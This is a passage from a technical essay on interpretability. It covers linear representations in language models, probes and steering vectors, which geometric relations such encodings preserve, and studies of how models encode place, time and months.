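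Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such codes too, but they did not test this. Such a code is less necessary for a transformer repeating a sequence, because attention can look up the stored activation for each earlier token. The GRU also decodes its state one step per token, feeding each output back in and updating the state, while a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to decode an activation. But large language models must also compress information, because they have far more features than dimensions.

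Transformers also rescale activations before each layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists this as a possible reason models would favour directions over lengths. Rescaling removes an activation's overall length but preserves the ratios between its coordinates, so it would not destroy an onion code. In the example above, the first coordinate remains 10.1 times the second.

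*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that the overall length of an activation vector carries information in some transformers, and suggests that it encodes how deeply a word is nested in a sentence's grammatical structure. This would be a problem for linear readout. Suppose the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both mean depth 1, and (2, 0) and (−2, 0) both mean depth 2. An affine probe's outputs for two opposite points always average to its constant term, which would have to be 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. But the paper calls its proposal a working hypothesis and limits it to models that use LayerNorm, one kind of rescaling. Even if length tracks depth, some direction might track it too.

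### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A probe can also work perfectly in one context and fail in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model yes-or-no questions, supplied each of the two answers in turn, and fitted a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones using the activation at "Yes" or "No". Their summary measure, the margin, is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, added up over the questions. A negative margin means the probe scores false answers higher than true ones overall.

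With no earlier conversation, the probe separated the answers to new questions cleanly. The researchers then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The margin became negative, and a similar probe for ethics also reversed. This suggests the probe had detected the answer the model was supposed to give, rather than the true one. The two are the same in normal use, so ordinary questions can't distinguish them.

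Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so the probe had to find a direction that still tracked the truth when the instructions reversed the answers. They then replayed conversations in which a model discussed its own consciousness or claimed spiritual powers connected with chakras. The margin stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but became negative again for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed similarly. In the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8 percent to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 percent on general facts.

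The reversal followed the role the model was playing. When a script had two language models argue about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. It changed much less after the model wrote a science-fiction story on a similar theme. Replaying other models' words in place of Gemma's own had the same effect. The 12-billion-parameter version showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. But those experiments used activations before the answer, so they don't show that the model uses the directions found by the probes.

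Truth may still have a linear encoding in Gemma despite these results. As with the discs in Othello, the direction's label may be wrong. If the direction encodes whether an answer fits the current role, its meaning stays the same throughout and only its agreement with the truth changes. The probes were also not trained on these conversations, so a different direction might track the truth across all of them. The consciousness questions are an awkward test because people disagree about the true answers, which is one reason the researchers included chakras. They also tested few conversations and have not identified the mechanism. The results do refute the assumption that a direction fitted in one context keeps its meaning in the next. Researchers usually make the same assumption when they interpret the features of sparse autoencoders.

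### Which claims do the counterexamples refute?

The table groups the cases by the claim they could undermine. It includes the colours of Othello discs, which for a time looked like a counterexample.

| Case | One direction per feature | Linear readout from a small subspace | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days and months | Refuted | Survives | Counting each day as a feature |
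| Numbers in addition | Refuted for periods 5, 10 and 100 | Survives | Counting each digit as a feature |
| Tokens in small GRUs | Refuted | Refuted | Nothing known, but no transformer is known to do this |
| Grammatical depth as length | Refuted if confirmed | Refuted if confirmed | A direction that also tracks depth |
| Truth in conversations | Not refuted | Not refuted | Evidence that no direction tracks truth in every context |
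| Colour of Othello discs | Not refuted | Not refuted | Evidence that the model uses colour itself, not "mine" and "yours" |

The claim about subspaces is nearly trivial unless it limits their size. Any seven points fit into six dimensions, and any hundred points fit into 99, so a large enough subspace can hold any feature with finitely many values. The circles and the helix are informative because they use far fewer dimensions: two for the seven days of the week, and at most nine for a hundred numbers.

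Engels, Michaud and colleagues propose a revised hypothesis that builds in such a limit. An activation is a sum

V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers describing one irreducible feature, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own small subspace. The subspaces of different features are nearly orthogonal, and only a few features are active at once. If every list has length one, this is the original picture of a weighted sum of directions. The revision is in one way stricter than the original, because it requires every feature to be irreducible, whereas the original does not say how independent its one-dimensional features must be.

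The number of dimensions is also more robust than the shape. Yao and colleagues point out that an invertible linear map keeps a plane a plane but can turn a circle of weekdays into a long, thin ellipse.

In language models, the established counterexamples show that some features need more than one direction, but they don't rule out encoding those features in a small subspace. The onion code is the only case here with strong evidence against any linear readout, and it comes from recurrent networks with 64 dimensions or fewer. Other failures of linearity concern relations between features. Lee and colleagues cite work in which no linear map took a company to its chief executive, but that doesn't show that the company or the executive lacks a linear encoding.

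## Which relations can a linear encoding preserve?

If a linear probe can recover a town's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations, the activations contain the town's position. But nearby towns may not have nearby activations, because the probe may stretch and tilt the activations to match the coordinates. Which relations the activations preserve depends on the function from positions to activations.

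### Homomorphisms and measurement scales

A homomorphism maps things so that whenever a relation holds among them, a matching relation holds among their images. In a strong homomorphism, the matching relation holds exactly when the original does. For example, assigning each town its temperature in degrees Celsius is a strong homomorphism, because one town is colder than another exactly when its number is smaller. Rizza (2025) describes how Suppes and Zinnes applied this idea to psychological traits in 1963. They treated a measurement scale as a strong homomorphism from a trait to a set of numbers, and studied the transformations that turn one valid scale into another.

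The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit is such a transformation. It turns 10, 20 and 30 degrees into 50, 68 and 86. The two gaps are still equal, but the second number is no longer twice the first, so the claim that the second temperature is "twice as warm" depends on the scale and is not a fact about the weather. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* says that science has little use for observations whose truth depends on the choice of scale. The same problem arises with activations, which have thousands of dimensions instead of one.

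A homomorphism can also preserve operations. If a model's encoding does this, we can get the activation for "jump twice" by applying a fixed operation to the activation for "jump". An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models*, measured how far small transformers were from doing this on artificial commands. The measure accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. This is a correlation, and the noise they added in some experiments might have damaged the representations and the accuracy separately.

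### Affine maps, similarities and isometries

An affine encoding sends a value z, such as a pair of map coordinates, to the activation Mz + b, where M is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. We assume that M doesn't flatten any direction, so different values get different activations. The encoding is a similarity if M stretches every direction by the same factor, and an isometry if that factor is 1. A homeomorphism is any continuous, one-to-one map with a continuous inverse, so it may also bend the space of values.

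| Encoding | What it always keeps | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Homeomorphism | Loops, connected pieces, order along a curve | 1950 comes between 1940 and 1960 |
| Affine map | Straight lines, parallels, betweenness, ratios of distance along one line | The bridge is a third of the way along the straight road from A to B |
| Similarity | Angles, nearest neighbours, ratios of any two distances | C is twice as far from A as B is |
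| Isometry | Distance itself | A and B are 3 kilometres apart |

Each kind of map also keeps everything in the rows above it.

Distances between activations aren't measured in kilometres, so for a single set of towns we can turn a similarity into an isometry by choosing a suitable unit. The stricter claim of isometry matters when we compare separate encodings. For example, a kilometre might correspond to the same distance in activation space for towns in France as for towns in Japan, or to the same distance in two layers of one model. Yao and colleagues note that activations grow longer from layer to layer, so distances in different layers aren't directly comparable.

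### Three towns on a stretched map

Put three towns at A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 4), and suppose a model stores them after multiplying the first coordinate by 10. A probe can divide that coordinate by 10 again, so it reads every position without error. But the distances have changed:

| Pair | On the map | In the activations |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 30 |
| A and C | 4 | 4 |
| B and C | 5 | 30.3 |

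A's nearest neighbour was B and is now C. The angle at B has shrunk from 53 degrees to about 8. The map preserves betweenness, as every affine map does. For example, the point halfway between B and C moves from (1.5, 2) to (15, 2), which is halfway between their new positions.

The more unevenly an encoding stretches space, the more it can change the order of distances. In this example, the encoding multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 and 10, so if one distance on the map is more than 10 times another, it is still longer in the activations. The distance from A to C is only 1.33 times the distance from A to B, so the encoding may reverse their order. The ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest measures how far an affine encoding is from a similarity, which has a ratio of 1.

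Prediction alone doesn't rule out such a stretch. In the earlier example with "man", "woman" and "king", the same kind of stretch changed which words were neighbours without changing any of the model's predictions.

Other features can change distances even if the model stores positions exactly. Suppose the towns keep their true coordinates, but the model also stores population along a third coordinate, which is 5 for B and 0 for the others. The distance from A to B is now √(9 + 25) ≈ 5.8, and A's nearest neighbour is again C. Researchers therefore have to specify the subspace in which they measure distance.

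### Encodings that bend

A linear probe can also read a value exactly from an encoding that isn't affine, such as the earlier parabola (x, x²). The values 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced, but the distances between their consecutive activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) are about 1.4 and 3.2, and the middle activation is not on the line between the other two. The probe preserves even spacing only in the other direction, from activations to readings. If one activation lies halfway between two others, the probe's reading for it lies halfway between theirs.

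*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests that a model may curve its encodings so that linear operations can compute more functions of the encoded value. This is useful because much of the processing between layers is linear. For example, if a model stores x as the point (x, x²) on a parabola, a dot product plus a constant can give x² − 6x + 9 = (x − 3)², the squared distance between x and 3. No linear operation could compute this if the model stored x along a straight line. Curving an encoding to make it more useful to the next layer can therefore make distances between encodings less faithful to distances between values.

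### Seven days in flat space

Some relations can't be preserved exactly in Euclidean space, however many dimensions it has. Let the distance between two days of the week be the fewest steps between them, counting in either direction. Monday is 1 from Tuesday, 2 from Wednesday and 3 from Thursday. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance between days k steps apart is 2 sin(πk/7). This gives 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95, which are in the right order, but their ratios are 1 : 1.80 : 2.25 instead of 1 : 2 : 3.

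No other arrangement keeps the ratios either. Tuesday is one day from both Monday and Wednesday, which are two days apart, so it would have to be exactly halfway between them. In the same way, Wednesday would have to be halfway between Tuesday and Thursday, and Thursday halfway between Wednesday and Friday. This puts Monday to Friday at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a straight line, but Monday and Friday should be only 3 apart, counting through the weekend.

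The ratios do come out right if we measure along the circle instead of straight across it. Modell and colleagues prove a general version of this. They scale each feature's representation to length 1 and assume that, for nearby values, its cosine similarity is a smooth function g of the squared distance d² between the values, and that it falls as d² grows. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, which for small d is approximately

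√(−2g′(0)) × d

The encoding scales every small step of a path by the same constant, so the length of any path along the curve of activations is proportional to the length of the matching path through the values.

In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but path lengths along the curve don't match the number of years between dates. They do match, with a correlation of 0.99, if each year's position is the logarithm of how long before 2019 it was. On that scale, the nine years from 1990 to 1999 take up 4.7 times as much of the curve as the nine years from 1900 to 1909. The scale has some rationale, since GPT-2 came out in 2019. But Modell and colleagues adopted it after the ordinary scale had failed their test, and one can make any curve look faithful with enough freedom to choose the distance.

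They also reexamined the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B and found that both loops extend into a third dimension. The following encoding is hypothetical, not one found in Mistral, but it shows how extra dimensions can help with distances. It has seven coordinates, one for each run of three consecutive days, and each day has a 1 for the three runs that include it and a 0 for the rest. Monday and Tuesday then differ in two coordinates, Monday and Wednesday in four, and Monday and Thursday in six. The squared distances are 2, 4 and 6, exactly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, but the arrangement takes up six dimensions instead of two.

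### A hub with three spokes

Euclidean space can't preserve the distances in a branching hierarchy either, as Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) prove in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. The distance between two points in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. Suppose "animal" is linked to "dog", "cat" and "horse". Each of the three is 1 from "animal" and 2 from the other two. In Euclidean space, "animal" must then be halfway between "dog" and "cat", so "cat" is directly opposite "dog". By the same argument, "horse" is directly opposite "dog". "Cat" and "horse" then occupy the same point, although they should be 2 apart. The only trees whose distances Euclidean space can preserve are chains without branches.

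Squared distances can match distances in the tree. If the hub is at (0, 0, 0) and the animals are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the squared distance is 1 from the hub to each animal and 2 between any two animals. Coenen and colleagues extend this to every tree by giving each link its own direction, at right angles to the others. A path of m links becomes m perpendicular steps of length 1, so the squared distance between its ends is m by Pythagoras's theorem. If a link has length w, as in the evolutionary trees of *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016), its step has length √w.

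A tree with n points fits exactly into n − 1 dimensions in this way. Random directions give an approximate fit because they are nearly orthogonal. The earlier example with shared "weekday" and "city" directions was such a tree, with Monday two links from Tuesday and four from Paris. The encoding preserves the order of the distances, but doubling the number of links increases the distance by only 41 percent. Coenen and colleagues suggest that this geometry explains why squared distances worked in earlier probes for grammatical trees. They also prove that no power of the distance below 2 works for every tree.

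Euclidean distance is the obstacle, since other distances can accommodate branches. City-block distance adds up the differences in each coordinate. With the hub at (0, 0) and the animals at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), every city-block distance is correct. *Isometric Embeddings of Finite Metric Trees* (2020) proves that n dimensions are enough for any tree with up to 2n endpoints. But city-block distance changes when we rotate the axes, so we could use it for activations only if we had a reason to think the model's axes were special.

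### Second-order isomorphism

In 1970 Shepard and Chipman proposed a looser standard for mental representations, called second-order isomorphism. The pattern of similarities among the representations must match the pattern among the things they represent. The representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, but it doesn't have to be square itself. To test this, researchers list the similarity of every pair of things and every pair of representations, then correlate the two lists, often using only ranks. Days on a circle match the calendar perfectly by rank. The stretched towns have a rank correlation of only 0.5 with the map, because the two shortest distances swap ranks.

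Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, used this idea to compare two domains within Google's Gemma 2 2B. They made a steering vector for each of 18 water words, such as "ice", "steam" and "boiling water", and for each temperature from −20 to 110 °C. They called the difference between two vectors a move. For example, the move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 to 100 °C. They computed the cosine between every pair of the 49 water moves, did the same for the corresponding temperature moves, and compared the two lists by rank.

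The rank correlation was 0.62 with the true labels and averaged 0.31 with shuffled labels. The shuffled average was this high because two moves that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever their labels are. At most one shuffle in 5,000 did as well as the true labels. But a water move and its temperature counterpart had an average cosine of only 0.07, so a shared "warmer" direction can't be the main explanation. The sparse autoencoder results were consistent with this, since the 20 strongest features for "boiling water" included none of the 20 strongest for 100 °C.

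This is good evidence that arrangements can match without sharing directions, though the match is partial. The comparison is between two parts of one model, and its only link to the world is the temperatures that Cowley and colleagues assigned to the words, such as 10 °C for fog and 12 °C for a puddle.

Correspondences of this general kind are easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that the relation inside the model may differ in kind from the relation outside it. For example, closeness between activations can correspond to similarity between colours. If we may choose the internal relation after seeing the data, we can match any seven activations to the seven days by calling the right pairs "neighbours". The match is informative only if we fix the internal relation in advance. Williams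 also argues that a correspondence isn't enough for representation unless the model exploits it.

### Which changes of coordinates leave a claim true?

The coordinates of an activation are partly arbitrary. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix and change the next layer's weights to undo this, the network's output stays the same, but distances and angles between the activations may change. Yao and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until researchers state which changes of coordinates would leave it true. For example, "B is halfway between A and C" stays true under every affine change. An uneven stretch can make "B is A's nearest neighbour" false, though similarities preserve it. Researchers should also state what kind of object they have found (a vector, a direction or a subspace), how they found it, and what property they claim it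 has.

Almost any claim still holds if researchers allow very few changes of coordinates, so Yao and colleagues measure a claim's strength by the largest set of changes under which it holds. At a minimum, that set should include every change that the architecture allows without altering the function the model computes. If such a change alters a measurement, the measurement doesn't describe that function.

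The cosine similarity between an attention head's keys can change without affecting the model's output. A head uses the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector to set how much one token draws on another. Suppose two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 10, all the dot products stay the same, and so does the model's output. But the keys are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

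KeyDiff saves memory by using cosine similarity to decide which stored keys to discard. According to Yao and colleagues, it could therefore discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. They propose measuring how much the attention scores would change if one key replaced another, since changes of coordinates like the one above don't affect that measure. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text. The rotation limits the possible changes of coordinates but still allows some planes to stretch more than others. None of these changes affects the residual stream, so angles measured there stay the same.

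Some measurements change even under rotations. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) examines a method that compares activations with copies made by shuffling each coordinate separately. Across five models, changes of coordinates that preserved the model's function reversed a median of 26 percent of the method's fixed-threshold decisions. Rerunning the method with a different random seed reversed none of 1,200 decisions, so repeating a measurement is a poor way to test whether it depends on arbitrary coordinates.

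One objection is that a trained model has particular weights, and their geometry is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they want evidence that the geometry is stable across training runs before anyone attributes it to more than that one model.

### Why probes and steering vectors transform differently

A probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers with one entry per dimension, but they respond differently to a change of coordinates. If every activation h becomes Th, then h + v becomes Th + Tv, so the steering vector v becomes Tv. A probe with weights w has to keep giving the same reading, so its new weights w′ must satisfy

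w′ · Th = w · h

for every h, which requires w′ = (T⁻¹)ᵀw. For the change that multiplies the first coordinate by 10, this gives:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Probe weights | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Dot product | 2 | 2 |
| Angle between them | 0° | 79° |

The dot product, which is the amount by which steering changes the probe's reading, stays the same. The angle goes from 0 to 79 degrees, although the steered model behaves exactly as before. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on the choice of metric, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary cosine applies the standard rule to whatever coordinates training happened to produce. The causal inner product is a proposed way to choose a better rule.

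The same caution applies to using probe weights as a steering vector. Yao and colleagues show that, with a fixed metric, converting a probe's direction into a steering direction is consistent under similarities, but converting its length is consistent only under isometries. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same rule for steering vectors. It also notes that the change of coordinates requires new weights in the next layer, so steering a fixed model cannot produce it.

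### Fitted maps need held-out points

With enough dimensions, a fitted map can reproduce relations that the activations don't encode. An affine probe on d dimensions has d + 1 adjustable numbers for each output. If there are no more than d + 1 activations, and they are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the probe can map them to any targets. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to 1,000 towns could reproduce their positions exactly, even after we shuffled the towns' names. A similar problem arises when researchers compare two models. Yao and colleagues cite a result that, if the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps generally can't distinguish two models.

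Even in two dimensions, three towns are too few for a test, because an affine map can turn any triangle into any other. A fourth town at (3, 4) makes a test possible. Under the stretch from earlier, the model stores it at (30, 4), and a probe fitted to A, B and C places it correctly. If the model stored it anywhere else, the probe would place it incorrectly. Only points left out of the fitting count as evidence, and the probe should also predict them better than one fitted to shuffled labels.

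Nonlinear probes need more care, because a flexible enough probe can learn to solve the task itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes using only families of probes that stay the same under affine changes of coordinates. Cowley and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the two lists of cosines without fitting a map between them.

A probe's success on new points doesn't show that the activations preserve distance, because the probe undoes any stretch before we see its output. To find the stretch, researchers can fit a map from positions to activations or compare distances among the activations directly.

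### A checklist for preserving relations

To show that a linear encoding preserves a relation, researchers need to establish the following:

1. They chose the relation among things, and the relation among activations that should match it, before looking for a match.
2. The relation fits the chosen geometry. Path distances around a week or in a branching tree don't fit Euclidean space, so a claim about them has to concern their order, their squares or lengths along a curve.
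3. For betweenness and for ratios along a line, the encoding itself is affine. A successful linear probe doesn't establish this, as the parabola shows.
4. For angles and for ratios between distances in different directions, the encoding also stretches all directions equally. Comparing distances across separate encodings requires a common unit as well.
5. Other features don't add to the distances in the subspace where the researchers measure them.
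6. The result survives changes of coordinates that preserve the model's function. Otherwise, the researchers name the metric they chose and limit the claim to the model they measured.
7. The same encoding holds in every context that the claim covers. The direction for truth that reversed during conversations would fail this condition.
8. Any fitted map works on new points, and works better than it does with shuffled labels.

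## How well do encodings of place and time preserve distances?

Place and time are good tests of whether a linear encoding preserves distances, because the true distances are easy to look up. Linear probes recover coordinates and dates quite accurately from language models. But a probe can be accurate even when the encoding distorts distances, as the example of the three towns showed, so we need separate evidence that the distances are preserved.

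### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set out to extract a literal map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models. They compiled six datasets, each with between 20,000 and 40,000 names. Three contained places, and the other three contained historical figures with the year of their death, artworks with their release date, and New York Times headlines with their publication date. They ran each name through the model, kept the activation at its last token, and fitted a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date. The probe was a ridge regression, which penalises large weights to limit overfitting. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the R² on names left out of the fitting was:

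| Dataset | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, 1950 to 2020 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines, 2010 to 2020 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes were hardly any better, so almost all the information that probes can find is linearly readable. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and was higher in larger models. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered accuracy considerably.

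An R² of 0.911 leaves 8.9 percent of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 30 percent of the standard deviation of the coordinates. Predictions this accurate are enough to put a city on the right continent, but they are little help in determining which of two nearby towns is closer to a third.

### A map or a list of countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised a more serious worry. Suppose a model has an orthogonal direction for each country and stores nothing else about location. For example, places in France have the activation (1, 0, 0), places in Germany (0, 1, 0) and places in Japan (0, 0, 1). A probe with weights (46, 51, 36) then gives every place the latitude of the middle of its country. Most of the variation in latitude is between countries, so the probe would score well on new places too. But the activation for France is the same distance, √2, from those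 for Germany and Japan. The activations don't encode how far apart the countries are, and the latitudes come from the probe's weights, which the researchers fitted using real coordinates.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the fitting. They scored each prediction by the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location than the prediction for the place itself. A perfect score is 0, and random guessing gives 0.5. They did the same with US states, the boroughs of New York, and centuries, decades or years. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average errors were:

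| Dataset | Block left out | Error with the block included | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

If the activations encoded only which country each place is in, a probe trained without a country would learn nothing about that country's direction. The error of 0.164 is far better than chance, so the activations encode more than that. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that they still can't rule out a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, such as "in Europe" and "in Scandinavia".

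When a country was left out while fitting a probe, the probe tended to place it in the right direction relative to the other countries, but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own, while the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. If the encoding were exactly affine and free of noise, the probe would place the missing country correctly, as it did with the fourth town in the earlier example. The errors suggest that the encoding is curved or irregular, although noise and the penalty on large weights could also cause them.

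The probe did much better on time than on place, but the test for time was also easier. Most of the centuries left out of its training data fall between centuries that were included, so the probe only has to interpolate.

Another control left out whole types of names, such as all books. The error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 for places in the world, but from 0.159 to 0.271 for artworks. The rank correlation for artworks stayed high, so the probe put them in roughly the right order but shifted their dates. With such a shift, a book and a song from the same year may be further apart in the activations than two books from different years.

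### An atlas, a globe and objects in a room

Even if a probe predicted latitude and longitude perfectly, distances between its outputs wouldn't match distances on the Earth. Two points on the equator at 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west are 2 degrees apart, but their longitudes differ by 358 degrees. In the LessWrong post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) therefore fitted a linear probe to three coordinates, treating each landmark as a point on a sphere. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the landmarks were Gurnee and Tegmark's, except about 7,000 whose country the model couldn't name. On the 20 percent of landmarks not used for fitting, the average error was 535 miles, measured straight through the Earth. This is about 14 percent of the Earth's radius, or roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

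A linear probe also recovered a flat atlas from the same model. If the model stored latitude and longitude along two straight directions and nothing else about location, a linear probe could recover the atlas but not the globe, because the globe's coordinates involve sines and cosines of latitude and longitude. Recovering both requires an encoding that is curved or has additional dimensions, like the parabola that gave access to both x and x². So the success of the globe probe doesn't show that the model's own geometry is a globe. The test landmarks were also a random fifth of the full set, so most countries would also appear in the data used to fit the probe, and an error of 535 miles doesn't establish how much location information the probe recovered beyond the country.

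These probes test what a model has learned about real places. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied positions that exist only in the prompt. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. The researchers then asked whether the relations combine like steps in space, so that the vector for "above and left" is the sum of the vectors for "above" and "left".

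In the full activation space, the sum and the actual vector for combinations like this had an average cosine similarity of 0.40, or an angle of 67 degrees. After projection onto a few principal components, the average similarity was 0.99 and the angle 6 degrees. A similarity of 0.40 is far above what random directions would give in thousands of dimensions, so the relations combine to some extent. But most of the actual vector lies outside the direction of the sum, and the two agree closely only in a small subspace that the researchers chose because it captured these relations.

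Tehenan and colleagues say that they did not study distances, and the sentences they used never state how far apart two objects are. Their figures still show a mismatch in length. In the small subspace, the vector for "above and left" pointed within 0.9 degrees of the predicted sum of the "above" and "left" vectors but ended 7.5 units away from it. Because the angle is so small, nearly all of this gap must come from a difference in length.

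### How word counts produce circles and curves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such geometry could come from. Their theory concerns word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. To a good approximation, training gives words i and j vectors whose dot product is

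w(i) · w(j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

We explained word analogies earlier with a co-occurrence ratio. Karkada and colleagues assume that for words on a common scale, such as months, years or places, the logarithm of this ratio depends only on the distance d between the two words, and they write it as C(d). January and March would then have the same value as June and August.

For the months, C fills a table with 12 rows, each a copy of the row above shifted by one place. Multiply this table by a wave that completes k cycles a year, cos(2πkj/12) for month j. The result for month j is a sum over all gaps a:

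Σ C(a) cos(2πk(j + a)/12) = [Σ C(a) cos(2πka/12)] × cos(2πkj/12)

The sine terms cancel because C is the same for a gap forwards and a gap backwards. The table returns the same wave, multiplied by the number in square brackets, λₖ. The same holds for sine waves, so the waves are the principal components of the month vectors. Up to a rotation and a common factor, month j is at

(√λ₁ cos(2πj/12), √λ₁ sin(2πj/12), √λ₂ cos(4πj/12), √λ₂ sin(4πj/12), …)

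The first two coordinates trace a circle, like those Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in language models. The next two complete two cycles per year and bend the circle into a saddle shape.

How much the encoding distorts distances depends on C(d), the association between words a distance d apart. Karkada and colleagues found that the counts for months and years roughly follow an exponential, C(d) = exp(−d/σ), where a larger σ means the association fades more slowly. If the whole scale has length 2 and contains many evenly spaced points, the wave with k cycles has a variance proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²k²). With σ = 0.5, the second pair of coordinates (k = 2) has 32 percent of the variance of the first, and the third has 15 percent. Slow waves dominate, so plots of the first two components look like clean circles.

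Years don't wrap around, so their waves have to fit an interval with two ends. With positions x from −1 to 1 and σ = 0.5, the first coordinate is proportional to sin(2.29x). It rises through most of the interval, peaks at x ≈ 0.69, and falls to 75 percent of its peak by the end. The second coordinate is a shifted cosine that takes similar values at both ends. Together, the two coordinates trace an open loop, and the higher-frequency waves add ripples to it.

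A linear probe can still read the position, because a straight line is itself a sum of waves. Around a cycle, Fourier's formula gives

x = (2/π) × [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

A probe that uses only the slowest wave reaches an R² of 0.61. This rises to 0.76 with two frequencies, 0.89 with five, and 0.94 with ten. Karkada and colleagues prove a general bound on the share of variance left unexplained. With r components, the bound falls in proportion to 1/r on a line, but only to 1/√r on a map. A probe can therefore score about as well as those on Llama 2 even if the encoding contains no straight timeline or flat map.

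This might also explain why the rank correlation rose much faster than R² as Gurnee and Tegmark gave their probes more of the leading principal components. The slowest wave would get most of the order right, and the faster ones would correct the spacing.

### Testing the theory, with and without the months' own counts

Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia and compared them with the waves that an exponential fitted to the counts would produce. The shapes matched well for months and years, and the researchers also found the predicted shapes in Google's Gemma 2 2B. For the 48 contiguous US states, which are unevenly spaced, they computed the predicted patterns numerically and found similar ones in the word embeddings, in Gemma and in a text-embedding model. They made this comparison by eye, and had also chosen the exponential's parameters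 by eye.

The exceptions reflect the text or the model's input format rather than the calendar or the map. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because of its other meaning, but in Gemma it moved towards its place on the circle when the prompt made clear that it was a month. The curve of years had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses so much that the counts for those years depend on more than the gap between them. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. The strongest pattern among its activations for US states reflected whether a state's name had one token or two.

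Karkada and colleagues simulated removing every sentence in which two months occur together by setting the co-occurrence count for each pair of months to the level expected by chance. These counts then held no information about the order of the months. In the 1,000-dimensional embeddings they computed from the altered data, the months still formed a circle in calendar order, and the dot products between them closely matched the values before the removal, so the distances between months were preserved as well as their order.

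The information about the order of the months came from the rest of the vocabulary, as it did when analogies still worked after their word pairs were deleted. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August". With only 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings keep the patterns that many words share. In a control experiment with embeddings for the 12 months and a few other words, ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

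### Near distances stretch and far distances level off

Karkada and colleagues do not calculate what their result does to distance, but this takes only a line of arithmetic. With C(0) = 1, the squared distance between two words is

‖w(i) − w(j)‖² = C(0) + C(0) − 2C(d) = 2 − 2 exp(−d/σ)

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that the scale runs from 1700 to 2020, so that a distance of 2 stands for 320 years:

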